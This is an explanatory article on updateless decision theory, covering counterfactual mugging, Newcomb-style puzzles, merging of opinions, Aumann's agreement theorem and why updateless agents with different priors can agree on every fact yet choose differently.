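# Persistent disagreement among updateless agents with different priors

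## Priors, policies and agents that do not update

In decision theory, an updateless agent judges its options by a fixed set of probabilities, which it holds before it observes anything and keeps whatever it observes afterwards. Most theories of rational choice instead describe agents that revise their probabilities as evidence comes in and choose each act by the revised probabilities. Such agents will often come to agree as they observe the same evidence, but two updateless agents can accept all the same facts and still rank the available actions differently, and more evidence may do nothing to bring them closer to agreement.

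The idea took its present form in 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, but philosophers had proposed similar rules earlier. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) traces it to David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies instead of single acts.

### The basic terms

Suppose a box holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it once in front of the agent, and offers a bet on a second toss of the same coin. The agent wins $10 if the second toss lands heads and loses $20 if it lands tails.

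The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible courses of events before it observes anything. Here the prior gives the fair coin and the two-headed coin a probability of one half each, so the chance of heads on the first toss is three quarters. The agent gets its posterior by conditioning the prior on an observation, which means ruling out every course of events that the observation excludes and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one. If the first toss lands heads, the posterior probability of the two-headed coin is two thirds, because that coin produces heads twice as often as the fair one, and the chance that the next toss also lands heads is five sixths. If the first toss lands tails, the coin is certainly the fair one.

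A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are four policies: bet in either case, never bet, bet only after heads, or bet only after tails. To compare them, the agent needs a measure of how good each outcome is, called its utility. For simplicity, this can be the number of dollars won or lost. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, decision theory recommends an option whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other. Under the prior, the expected utility is $3.75 for betting only after heads, $2.50 for betting in either case, $0 for never betting, and −$1.25 for betting only after tails.

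An updating agent, one that chooses each act by its current posterior, has no need to compare policies. It waits for the first toss. If the coin lands heads, the bet is worth $5 by the posterior and the agent takes it. If the coin lands tails, the bet is worth minus $5 and the agent declines. Its conduct matches the best policy by the prior, and a short piece of algebra explains why. In a problem like this one, the expected utility of a policy π is

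EU(π) = Σ P(o) × EU(π(o) | o)

where the sum runs over the possible observations o, P(o) is the prior probability of o, and the last factor is the expected utility of the act π(o) by the posterior after o. Each act turns up in only one term of the sum. An agent that picks the best act for each observation separately therefore also gets the highest total. But the formula holds only if the agent's payoff after one observation does not depend on what it does, or would do, after another.

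### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known problem in which that condition fails is from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009). The version here uses the sums in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto 2024). An honest predictor, who can work out how the agent would behave in situations that never arise, tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return, and the agent may refuse. On tails, the predictor checks whether the agent would have paid on heads and, if so, gives the agent $1000.

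Before the toss, a commitment to pay is plainly attractive. It costs $100 in half the cases and brings $1000 in the other half:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1000 = $450

A commitment to refuse is worth nothing. The problem has two branches, where a branch is a possible course of events, distinguished from others by what the agent observes in it. An updating agent that has seen heads gives the tails branch a probability of zero, so the $1000 no longer affects its decision. It refuses because it is now choosing between losing $100 and losing nothing, although before the coin landed it would gladly have signed a contract to pay. The predictor foresees this refusal, so the agent gets nothing on tails either.

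Nesov's original version reverses the sides of the coin and offers a prize of $10,000, which raises the expected value of paying, calculated before the toss, to $4,950. The game happens only once, and paying the $100 brings no goodwill or other benefit. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it cannot contract with a third party beforehand to forfeit $1000 if it refuses to pay. With Soto's amounts, paying is the better policy even if the predictor is fallible, as long as it is right more than 55 percent of the time.

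Cross-branch stakes are payoffs in one branch that depend on what the agent does, or would do, in another. They break the formula because paying on heads now also affects the tails term, so choosing the best act in each branch separately no longer gives the best policy. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, choosing by the prior and choosing by the posterior give the same policy in normal problems. They can give different policies when the agent's payoff depends on how it would behave given inputs it did not receive.

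### How an updateless agent chooses

An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its fixed prior. In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, that policy includes paying on heads, so the agent pays when it sees heads.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes this as a procedure. The agent first computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs that it might implement, without using any actual input, and keeps the one with the highest. When an input arrives, the agent returns the output that the mapping assigns to it. As long as it remembers the mapping, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

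*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that, to act as it would have committed itself to act, an agent must both select a policy instead of an act and evaluate that policy without conditioning on its observations. An agent that compared policies after conditioning on heads would give the tails branch no weight, so it would keep its $100.

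The agent also has to choose the policy as a whole. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), which introduced the theory, had the agent use its prior but pick each output separately. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a case where this fails. The agent sees the result of a coin toss and may take $10 or $20, but it receives nothing if it would have chosen differently on the other result. If it expects that it would have taken $10 on the other result, its best choice for this result alone is also $10. An agent that chooses both outputs together takes $20 on either result. Dai revised the theory in 2010 so that the agent chooses its outputs together.

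Despite its name, an updateless agent can act on what it observes and have reason to seek information. In the bet with the two coins, the best policy by the prior is to bet after heads and decline after tails, so an updateless agent watches the first toss and responds as an updating agent would. In Dai's example, an urn contains five red and five white balls, and before each draw an agent must state the probability that the next ball will be red. A logarithmic rule scores the answers, giving more credit the more probability the agent put on the colour that came up. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to state the share of red balls among those that remain: one half at the start, four ninths after one red ball, and three eighths after two. An agent that updates after every draw makes the same predictions, but Dai's agent makes them without changing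 the weight of any possible order.

*Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010), a forum post on updateless decision theory, explains this by what a choice can affect. An agent's choice after one observation normally doesn't affect the branches where it observes something else. Those branches keep their old weight in the calculation, but they add the same constant to every option and so don't change the ranking. They matter only when a choice in one branch affects the outcome in another. The agent that pays on heads knows that the coin landed heads, but it still judges the policy of paying by its results in both branches, each weighted at one half.

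An updateless agent may also follow a policy that ignores a fact if, under its prior, it expects to lose more than it gains by acting on that fact. In bargaining, this can lead to a race to commit first.

### Why some theorists want such agents

Much of the appeal of updatelessness is consistency over time. LessWrong calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if it would sometimes strictly prefer to commit early to a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. People who set an early alarm and then keep pressing snooze are inconsistent in this way because they value rewards differently as the rewards get closer. Counterfactual mugging produces the same conflict in an agent whose values never change, because the agent has seen how a coin landed. An updateless agent avoids the conflict because its earlier and later selves judge the same set of policies by the same standard.

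Such an agent also doesn't need contracts, penalties or other outside devices to bind itself. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this advantage with a puzzle called Transparent Newcomb. An agent faces two transparent boxes, one of which holds $1000. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time puts $1 million in the other box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty. An updating agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because the money is already there. The predictor usually anticipates this and leaves the box empty, so the agent wins only about $11,000 on average. A binding commitment to take only the million when it is there raises the average to $990,010. An agent that acts as it would have committed itself to act wins the same amount, even if it never had the chance to commit.

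The cost of updating is even clearer in a symmetrical version of the mugging. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then pays $1000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Agents that always pay end with $900 either way, while agents that always refuse end with nothing.

This matters in practice to people who work on AI because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, others can copy or inspect a program's source code, which makes accurate prediction of its behavior much more realistic than for a human. An updating system that expected such predictions would have a reason to rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that considers only what its acts cause would modify itself to do well in problems of this kind that begin after the change, but would still do badly in those where someone had obtained its original code beforehand.

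Some people deny that any of this counts in favour of updateless choice. According to the standard view in decision theory, as Schwarz (2018) summarises it in *On Functional Decision Theory*, irrationality is sometimes rewarded. For example, a blackmailer leaves alone a victim known to refuse whatever the consequences. On that view, the updating agent in the mugging chooses correctly but is unlucky to meet a predictor who rewards a different disposition. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard theory along related lines in 2004. They granted that it can lead agents who cannot bind themselves into disastrous sequences of choices, but denied that this counts against it. Meacham (2010) rejects this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*. The dispute is about whether to assess the act in the situation at hand or the policy behind it. The sums of money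 cannot settle this, because both sides agree on them.

People are drawn to updateless choice for different reasons. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a 2023 forum post, distinguishes a general commitment made in advance, a direct concern for what happens in worlds the agent does not observe, the suspicion that one may be the predictor's simulation, and dissatisfaction with every alternative. The agent's motivation affects the result. For instance, an agent that adopts the general commitment partway through its life will judge by the probabilities it held at that moment, which reflect whatever it had already learned. Dai has since expressed doubt, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, about whether the theory is on the right track, and lists several unsolved problems.

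### The choice of prior

The definition of an updateless agent does not specify its prior. This is easy to miss in counterfactual mugging, because the coin is fair and everyone assigns it even odds. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a post from the summer of 2009, traces the two probabilities of one half in the calculation to the predictor, who described the coin as fair. If the agent shifts enough probability from tails to heads, refusing becomes the best policy.

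As cousin_it remarks, the theory can use any prior. One candidate for general use treats the history of the world as the output of a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) given random input. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* objects that such a prior should express complete ignorance but already contains information about which machine its author picked, and finds no way to write down a starting prior free of such choices. An artificial agent's designer may choose its prior. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which deals with AI agents in general rather than updateless ones, describes such a prior as "simply an algorithmic component chosen by the designer".

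Different designers may choose different components. If an updating agent starts with an odd prior, experience may correct it. An updateless agent also responds to experience, but it keeps ranking its policies by its original prior. What happens when two updateless agents start from different priors?

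## How updating agents come to agree

Updating agents can come to agree in two ways. Agents with different priors may observe the same evidence until their posteriors are almost equal, a process called the merging of opinions. Agents with the same prior but different evidence may tell each other their posteriors and revise them until they match.

### Merging of opinions

Suppose two agents, an optimist and a sceptic, disagree about a hypothesis. The optimist gives it prior odds of 9 to 1 and the sceptic 1 to 9, so their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Both then observe the same evidence, which is 10,000 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false. This factor is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the formula for conditioning on evidence, multiplies each agent's odds by it:

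posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The optimist ends with odds of 90,000 to 1, a probability of about 0.99999. The sceptic ends with odds of about 1,111 to 1, or 0.9991. The gap between their probabilities has shrunk from 0.8 to less than 0.001.

Measured in odds, though, the agents are as far apart as before. The optimist's odds are still 81 times the sceptic's, because the rule multiplied both by the same number. More evidence of the same kind would not change this factor, but the difference no longer matters for most decisions. For the chance to win $1 if the hypothesis is true, the optimist would now risk up to $90,000 and the sceptic up to about $1,111. They disagree only about bets with stakes between those amounts, and few real choices involve risking so much to gain so little.

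In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about agents in this position. This version follows QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*. Let P and Q be two agents' priors over endless sequences of observations, and suppose that Q gives zero probability to every event that has zero probability under P. After n shared observations, let dₙ be the largest difference between the agents' probabilities for any future event. Then, with probability one according to Q, dₙ tends to zero as n grows. If the condition also holds with P and Q exchanged, so that neither agent rules out anything the other thinks possible, each is certain in advance that their forecasts will merge.

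The proof tracks the ratio between the probabilities that the two priors gave to the observations so far. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio converges to a finite limit above zero, though not necessarily to one. If the agents still disagreed much about the future, further observations would favour one agent's forecasts over the other's and keep changing the ratio. So once the ratio has almost stopped changing, the agents nearly agree about the future.

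A simulation from QuantEcon illustrates both points. Two agents watch the same coin, which lands heads 65 percent of the time. The sceptic starts by expecting heads one time in nine and the optimist eight times in nine, but neither rules out any range of biases. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about 0.01. The largest difference over all future events has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. It is bigger than the gap for a single toss because some events depend on a great many tosses. Yet the optimist's prior gave the actual sequence about 59 times the probability that the sceptic's prior gave it, and as the tosses continue this factor approaches about 76. (Strictly, a related theorem about coins of fixed bias explains the merging in this case, because both priors give zero probability to a bias of exactly 0.65.)

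Merging can also be slow. QuantEcon simulated 80 more coins, with biases drawn at random from the sceptic's prior. After 2,000 tosses, dₙ was still 0.30 or more for about a third of them. Merging was slowest for coins with a chance of heads below 1 in 250, a range to which the optimist's prior gave almost no probability.

If the theorem's condition fails, evidence may not bring the agents any closer to agreement. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time and another is certain that it lands heads 75 percent of the time. Both give positive probability to every finite run of tosses, so neither ever observes anything it had ruled out. But each rules out the long-run frequency that the other expects. Neither ever revises its forecast, so their probabilities of heads on the next toss stay 0.45 apart.

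### Aumann's theorem

Merging requires the agents to observe the same things. Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves that if two people start from the same prior, called a common prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The two people may have quite different evidence, and they don't have to reveal it to each other.

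In his proof, Aumann represents each agent's information as a partition of the possible states of the world into cells. The agent learns which cell contains the true state but cannot distinguish between the states in it. Let S be the smallest set of states that contains the true state and is a union of whole cells in each agent's partition. Aumann shows that an event is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state in S.

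Now suppose it is common knowledge that the first agent's posterior for an event A is q₁. The agent must then have this posterior in every one of its cells within S. Averaging over those cells, with each weighted by its prior probability, gives

p(A | S) = q₁

where p is the prior. The same reasoning with the second agent's cells gives p(A | S) = q₂, so q₁ and q₂ are equal.

Both equations use the same p because the agents have a common prior. If they have different priors p₁ and p₂, the argument shows only that q₁ = p₁(A | S) and q₂ = p₂(A | S), and these can be any two probabilities. Such agents can know all about each other's opinions and trust each other completely without agreeing.

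Even with a common prior, agents who know each other's posteriors can still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and an event A that is true in states 1 and 4. The first agent learns whether the state is among the first two or the last two. The second agent learns only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, the first agent's posterior for A is 1/2 and the second agent's is 1/3. Each agent can work out the other's posterior. But the second agent cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 the first agent would not know whether the second agent's posterior was 1/3 or 1. The posteriors are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

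### Exchanging estimates

These two agents can reach agreement by announcing their posteriors. The second agent announces 1/3. This rules out state 4, where it would have announced 1. The first agent then announces 1/2, the same number as before. The second agent still learns from this, because in state 3 the first agent would now have announced 0. The second agent therefore rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

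The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis introduced this procedure in 1982. If the agents have a common prior and the number of possible states is finite, it always ends in agreement. It works because each agent can infer something about the other's evidence from the other's posterior. In another of Aumann's examples, two people share a prior that treats every bias of a coin as equally likely. Each privately observes one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, both can infer that the coin has landed once on each side, and both move to 1/2. If neither knew how many tosses the other had seen, they might need several more rounds.

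The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how many rounds such conversations take. Aaronson had suspected that they might be absurdly long, which would explain why honest and rational people still disagree. The answer turned out to be the opposite. For two agents with a common prior to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to exchange on the order of

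1 / (δε²)

messages. For agreement within 0.1 with 95 percent probability, that is some constant times 2,000. The number does not depend on how much the agents know, and the bound still holds if each message contains only two bits. Calculating the messages is much harder. Aaronson gives a method for agents with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which makes it impractical.

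Agents who follow this procedure talk differently from people. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 percent, and Alice replies with 90 percent. If they have a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 percent on average. It may be somewhat higher or lower, depending on what else Bob knows, but she should not expect him to move only part of the way towards her.

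Three recent papers relax other premises of Aumann's theorem but keep the common prior. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) builds on an earlier result that replaces common knowledge with a weaker condition. The agents need only give probability p or more to the facts about each other's posteriors, to each other's believing those facts to that degree, and so on. Their posteriors can then differ by at most 1 − p. The paper extends this result to ways of representing belief other than probabilities. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) derives similar limits on disagreement that also apply when noise distorts the agents' messages. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (Cepollaro and Di Biagio, 2026) shows that the theorem does not require Aumann's assumption that the world has some true state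 for the agents to learn about. It is enough for the agents to start with the same probabilities for everything they might observe, so the theorem also holds for quantum measurements.

### Evidence that agents cannot read with certainty

The economist John Harsanyi defended the common prior assumption in 1968, arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. The assumption is now standard in economics, where it also supports the no-trade theorem, a result about when agents will refuse to bet with each other. Aumann was more cautious. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree heartily. This might be evidence against the assumption, or they might suspect each other of systematic errors in handling evidence. He added that trying to reconcile probabilities makes sense as an exchange of information, but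 not if people's priors differ innately.

Economists usually justify the assumption by arguing that people who learn from enough shared experience will come to agree, and can then reason as if they had always had the same prior. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) showed in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* that this argument fails when people are unsure how to interpret the evidence.

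In one model, two agents want to know whether the state of the world is A or B. They observe the same endless series of signals, each of which is either a or b. If both agents are certain that the signals match the state more than half the time, they expect to learn the state and agree, even if they disagree about how accurate the signals are. They no longer expect this if they give some probability to every level of accuracy, including levels at which the signals are wrong more often than right.

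A simplified case with two levels of accuracy shows why. Both agents assign probability 0.9 to the signals being right 70 percent of the time, and 0.1 to their being right 30 percent of the time. In the long run, 70 percent of the signals are a. Either the state is A and the signals are mostly right, or the state is B and they are mostly wrong. Even an endless series of signals therefore favours A by only 9 to 1. An optimist with prior odds of 9 to 1 on A ends at 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. A sceptic with prior odds of 1 to 9 ends at even odds, a probability of 0.5. Their odds always differ by a factor of 81, as in the earlier example, but here the evidence never becomes strong enough to bring their probabilities close together.

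Acemoglu and colleagues derive a general formula for where an agent ends up. If the share of a signals tends to ρ, then

limiting odds on A = prior odds on A × f_A(ρ) / f_B(1 − ρ)

where f_A(ρ) is the density (roughly, the relative probability) that the agent gives to an accuracy of ρ if the state is A, and f_B(1 − ρ) is the density it gives to an accuracy of 1 − ρ if the state is B. Either of these would produce the observed share of a signals. Both densities are positive and finite, so even an infinite amount of evidence multiplies the agent's odds by only a finite amount. Two agents with the same densities but different prior odds therefore disagree for ever. Each also knows this in advance, and gives a probability of one to their disagreeing in the end.

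Agents can even disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Suppose two agents both start at even odds on A, but one thinks the signals are mostly right with probability 0.9 and the other with probability only 0.1. If 70 percent of the signals are a, the first agent ends with a probability of 0.9 for A and the second with 0.1. Acemoglu and colleagues see a similar pattern in the dispute over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. People who believed the weapons existed presumably took contrary reports from inspectors to be biased.

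This does not contradict the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which concerns forecasts of what the agents will observe. In both numerical examples, the agents agree that about 70 percent of future signals will be a. They disagree about the state behind the signals, and their payoffs may depend on that state. In the Iraq case, the existence of the weapons mattered, not the frequency of reports about them. The examples do not contradict Aumann's theorem either. By the end, the agents have no private information and each knows the other's posterior, so their posteriors are common knowledge. The posteriors differ because the agents never had a common prior.

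Acemoglu and colleagues also ask whether this disagreement disappears as the agents become almost certain how accurate the signals are. This depends on how quickly an agent's probabilities fall off for levels of accuracy far from the one it expects. If they fall off fast, as in a normal distribution, the agents agree in the limit. If they fall off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, disagreement can survive however small their doubt about accuracy becomes. Each agent then expects to learn the state, but expects the share of a signals to surprise the other agent so much that the other fails to learn from them.

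### Agreement without a common prior

People and AI systems may well start from different priors. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much they would have to communicate to agree anyway. In the simplest case, one person and one AI system want to estimate a single quantity that depends on which of D possible states is the true one. According to Nayebi's main theorem, they can come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after exchanging on the order of

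D + 1 / (ε²δ²)

messages. Unlike Aaronson's bound, this one grows with the number of states. A task with 50 independent yes-or-no features has 2⁵⁰ states, or about a million billion. For computers and people with limited powers of calculation, who may also misunderstand each other's messages, Nayebi's bound grows exponentially with the number of states.

As in the procedure for agents with a common prior, the agents first announce their estimates in turn and use each announcement to rule out states. After each round, they check whether some single prior could have produced all their current posteriors. Once their partitions are fine enough, such a prior exists whatever priors they began with. They can then proceed as if they had shared it from the start, and a version of Aaronson's bound applies to the rest of the conversation.

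Nayebi also proves a lower bound on the communication that some problems require, whatever procedure the agents use. The bound grows with the number of agents, the number of tasks and the precision required, but not with D. The huge amount of communication for large D is an upper bound for this procedure, and Nayebi does not show that every other procedure would need as much.

A more serious limitation is that the proof in the first version of the paper assumes that as long as the agents disagree, some announcement will soon surprise one of them and let it rule out more states. This is false for agents with no private information. Suppose the optimist and the sceptic know each other's priors and have observed nothing. Each can predict exactly what the other will announce, so neither can rule out any states, and the two stay at 0.9 and 0.1 however long they talk. The procedure works for all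 priors only if the agents' combined information is enough to tell the states apart.

If the procedure finds a common prior, that prior has to reproduce only the agents' posteriors. It may weight the states an agent has ruled out very differently than the agent's original prior did. An updating agent loses nothing by adopting it, because those states no longer affect its choices.

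## What updateless agents still dispute once they agree on the facts

An updateless agent still takes into account states it has ruled out if its present choice affects what happens in them. Its choice then depends partly on the prior odds it gave those states relative to the actual one, so two agents with different priors can know exactly the same facts and choose differently. This disagreement disappears when the choice doesn't affect payoffs in the ruled-out states, because their prior weights then cancel.

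### When the weights cancel

The value of a policy π, judged by a prior P, is a sum over branches:

EU(π) = Σ P(b) × U(b, π)

where P(b) is the prior probability of branch b, and U(b, π) is the utility of what happens in b if the agent follows π. Suppose that U(b, π) depends only on the act that π prescribes for what the agent observes in b. When the agent considers what to do after some observation o, the other branches then drop out of the comparison, as cousin_it explained. For each act a, this leaves

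Σ P(b) × U(b, a)

where the sum runs over the branches in which the agent observes o. Dividing by P(o), the total prior probability of those branches, turns this into the expected utility of a by the posterior. The division shrinks or stretches every act's total by the same factor and leaves their order alone. The agent therefore picks the act that an updating agent with the same prior would pick. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai points out that the agent never has to carry out the division. It can simply ignore the possible worlds that its output does not affect, without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest.

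In such problems, everything that holds for updating agents with different priors also holds for updateless ones. If the agents' posteriors merge, their choices do too, except on bets with very lopsided stakes. If the evidence is ambiguous in the way Acemoglu and colleagues describe, the agents' choices may continue to differ, but the same is true of two updating agents.

In the example of the box with a fair coin and a two-headed coin, an optimist gives the two-headed coin a prior probability of 1/2, and a sceptic gives it 1/10. Someone tosses the drawn coin several times and then offers the usual bet on the next toss, which wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. The bet is worth taking if the odds on the two-headed coin are better than 1 to 2. Each head doubles these odds, and a single tail reduces them to zero. The optimist's best policy is to bet unless a tail has turned up. The sceptic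 starts at odds of 1 to 9, so should bet only after at least three heads and no tails. The agents will always disagree about betting after two heads, which only the optimist approves of. But after they have seen three tosses, their policies lead to the same act whatever happens next.

### When payoffs cross branches

Now suppose that an act after o also changes what happens in branches where the agent observes something else. Its advantage over the alternative has two parts, one for each group of branches. After division by P(o), the advantage is

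gain here + (P(there) / P(here)) × gain there

where "here" stands for the branches that fit the agent's observation and "there" for the others that its act affects. Each gain is an average over the branches in its group, weighted by their prior probabilities. The ratio in brackets is the prior odds of the excluded branches against the actual ones. An updating agent would set it to zero. An updateless agent keeps it at its original value. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, a forum post on a variant of the theory, makes a finer division of the same kind. It separates an act's effects on the future from its effects on other branches, and adds terms for effects on the past and for mistakes the agent expects its later self to make.

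In counterfactual mugging, let t be the prior probability of tails. The agent pays $100 on heads and receives $1000 on tails if it would have paid, so the policy of paying is worth

t × $1000 − (1 − t) × $100

Paying has positive expected value if t, the prior probability of tails, is greater than 1/11, or about 0.09. Suppose that an optimist about tails has a prior of 0.5 and a sceptic has a prior of 0.05. The optimist values paying at $450, and the sceptic values it at minus $45. Both then watch the coin land heads, so they agree that no $1000 will arrive. The optimist still hands over the money, while the sceptic keeps it.

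The agents can agree on every fact, including that the predictor is honest, what it would have done on tails, and what each of them is about to do. Aumann's theorem guarantees only equal posteriors, which the agents already have.

The size of the stakes determines whether two priors lead to different acts. When paying costs c and the prize is R, an agent pays if its prior odds on tails exceed c/R. The optimist's odds are 1 and the sceptic's are 1/19, so with a $1000 prize, where c/R is 1/10, the optimist pays and the sceptic refuses. In Dai's own example the prize is $10,000, which lowers the ratio to 1/100, and both agents pay. Evidence doesn't change the range of stakes over which these two agents disagree. Agents whose posteriors merge also have such a range, but evidence keeps moving it towards stakes that rarely come up.

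The sceptic has no reason to defer to the predictor's view that the coin is fair, though the optimist might appeal to it. A comment under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a post by the decision theorist Abram Demski, describes a predictor that asks for $10 and offers $1 million in a world that was incredibly unlikely by the agent's own prior. The comment calls this predictor "a cheapskate not worth dealing with", since the agent is trying to do well by its own prior, and the predictor's belief that this world was likely does not make the offer good by that standard.

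### Fresh coins and a single coin

Evidence may still change the sceptic's decision to refuse. Suppose the sceptic gives tails a probability of 0.05 because they assign 0.9 to the coin being two-headed and 0.1 to it being fair. The agents may examine the coin before they answer. If the coin lands tails, the predictor checks what they would have done after seeing heads and finding the coin to be fair.

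Instead of refusing, the sceptic can now do better by paying only if the coin turns out to be fair. This policy costs $100 with probability 0.05 and brings $1000 with probability 0.05, for an expected gain of $45. The sceptic and the optimist therefore both pay if the coin is fair. The payment and the reward fall in two branches that both contain a fair coin, and any agent that accepts the coin is fair gives those branches equal weight. The sceptic's doubt about the coin makes both branches less likely but does not change the odds between them.

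The same reasoning applies if the predictor plays the game every week with a new toss of one coin whose bias nobody knows. The agents see every result. On tails, the predictor checks what the agent would have done that week on heads, after the same earlier results. Call those earlier results h. The prior odds that matter in a given week are

P(h, tails) / P(h, heads) = P(tails | h) / P(heads | h)

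The right-hand side contains only the agent's forecasts for the next toss, and under the usual conditions those forecasts merge as h grows. Suppose the optimist starts out treating every bias as equally likely, while the sceptic starts with the prior the optimist would have after seeing 18 heads in a row. After n tosses with k tails, the optimist's forecast for tails is (k + 1)/(n + 2) and the sceptic's is (k + 1)/(n + 20). These are 0.5 and 0.05 before the first toss, and 0.5 and 0.2 after ten tosses with five tails. The later forecasts both exceed 1/11, so both agents then pay if the next toss lands heads. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski holds that a good theory should produce this result, with an agent that faces repeated muggings with independent coins eventually learning to pay.

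Demski also describes a repeated mugging in which this does not happen. In a version with the coin sides and prize used here, the predictor asks for $100 after heads and returns a week later with the same request, explaining that it is still using the original toss. It will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed tails, it would have brought the agent $1000 in each week that the agent would have paid on heads.

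Judged by their own priors, the optimist values each payment at $450 and the sceptic values it at minus $45. If each dollar counts equally, these values don't change between the first week and the hundredth. By then the optimist has paid $10,000 and received nothing, but still endorses the policy. Demski suspects that many people who would pay at first would feel foolish by then, but for an updateless agent, paying forever is the same choice as paying once, on a larger scale.

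With a fresh toss each week, the branches linked in that week's game share a longer history each time, which brings the agents' odds closer together. With a single toss, the branches separate once, and later visits only confirm which branch the agent is in, which it already knew. Evidence can settle a dispute over prior odds if the agents would have it in both linked branches, but not if it only tells the branches apart.

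The agents may also dispute the odds of something that has little to do with the coin. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives it a one-half chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there greatly reward agents whose policies match what an updating agent would do. An updateless agent with this prior may refuse to pay in a mugging on Earth because a policy of refusing could earn it the lizards' reward.

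Suppose the reward is $10,000 and everyone agrees that the coin on Earth is fair. For an agent that gives Lizard World a probability of 0.01, paying is worth 0.99 × $450 − 0.01 × $10,000, or about $346. For an agent that gives it a probability of 0.1, paying is worth −$595. Both agents can live on Earth and agree on everything about it, yet only the first will pay. Demski concludes that an updateless agent with a broad prior may never learn to handle the problems it actually faces, and therefore wants agents to be able to revise their priors.

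### Gains under every prior

Updateless agents with different priors agree on many problems where a choice in one branch affects payoffs in another. If one policy does better than every alternative in every branch, it has the highest expected utility under any prior. Demski calls cases "all-upside" when updateless reasoning makes the agent better off in the situation where it decides. The mugging is a "mixed-upside" case, in which the agent gives something up and the gain goes to possible selves it no longer believes in.

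Demski's example of an all-upside case is a puzzle called Agent Simulates Predictor. An open box holds $1000. A closed box holds $1 million if a predictor with modest computing power expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. If it does so and treats the result as settled, it will take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this by simple reasoning, so it leaves the closed box empty. An agent that sticks to the policy of taking only the closed box finds $1 million in it. The agent can see that this policy is better without any particular prior over coins or worlds.

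In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, whether paying has a higher expected value "depends entirely on one's prior", as Demski puts it. The optimist ends up $100 poorer, as both the optimist and the sceptic expected, so neither can point to a result that the other would accept as a sign of success.

Whether a case is all-upside depends on the whole set of policies the agents can choose from. In the symmetrical mugging, the predictor asks for $100 on either side of the coin. Every prior ranks always paying above always refusing, so the case appears all-upside if those are the only two policies considered. But an agent can also treat the two sides differently. If the sceptic refuses on heads and pays on tails, he gets $1000 on heads and loses $100 on tails. With a probability of 0.95 on heads, this policy is worth $945, compared with $900 for always paying. The sceptic therefore still refuses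 on heads, and the optimist still pays.

### Priors as degrees of concern

According to Dai, the optimist and the sceptic can agree on the facts and still disagree, because they differ in how much they care about each possible world.

Years before updateless decision theory existed, Dai (2001) proposed in *relevance of the real measure*, a message to a mailing list on theories of many universes, that all possible universes exist and that no objective weights attach to them. The weights belong to the utility function and express how much a person cares about each universe. Suppose universes A and B have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and share the same history until an experiment comes out differently in each. Before the experiment, someone offers a bet that pays $10 in A and costs $10 in B. The standard advice is to take it, because A has the greater weight. Dai replied that this assumes a person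 cares about universes in proportion to their weights. Someone who cared only about B would decline.

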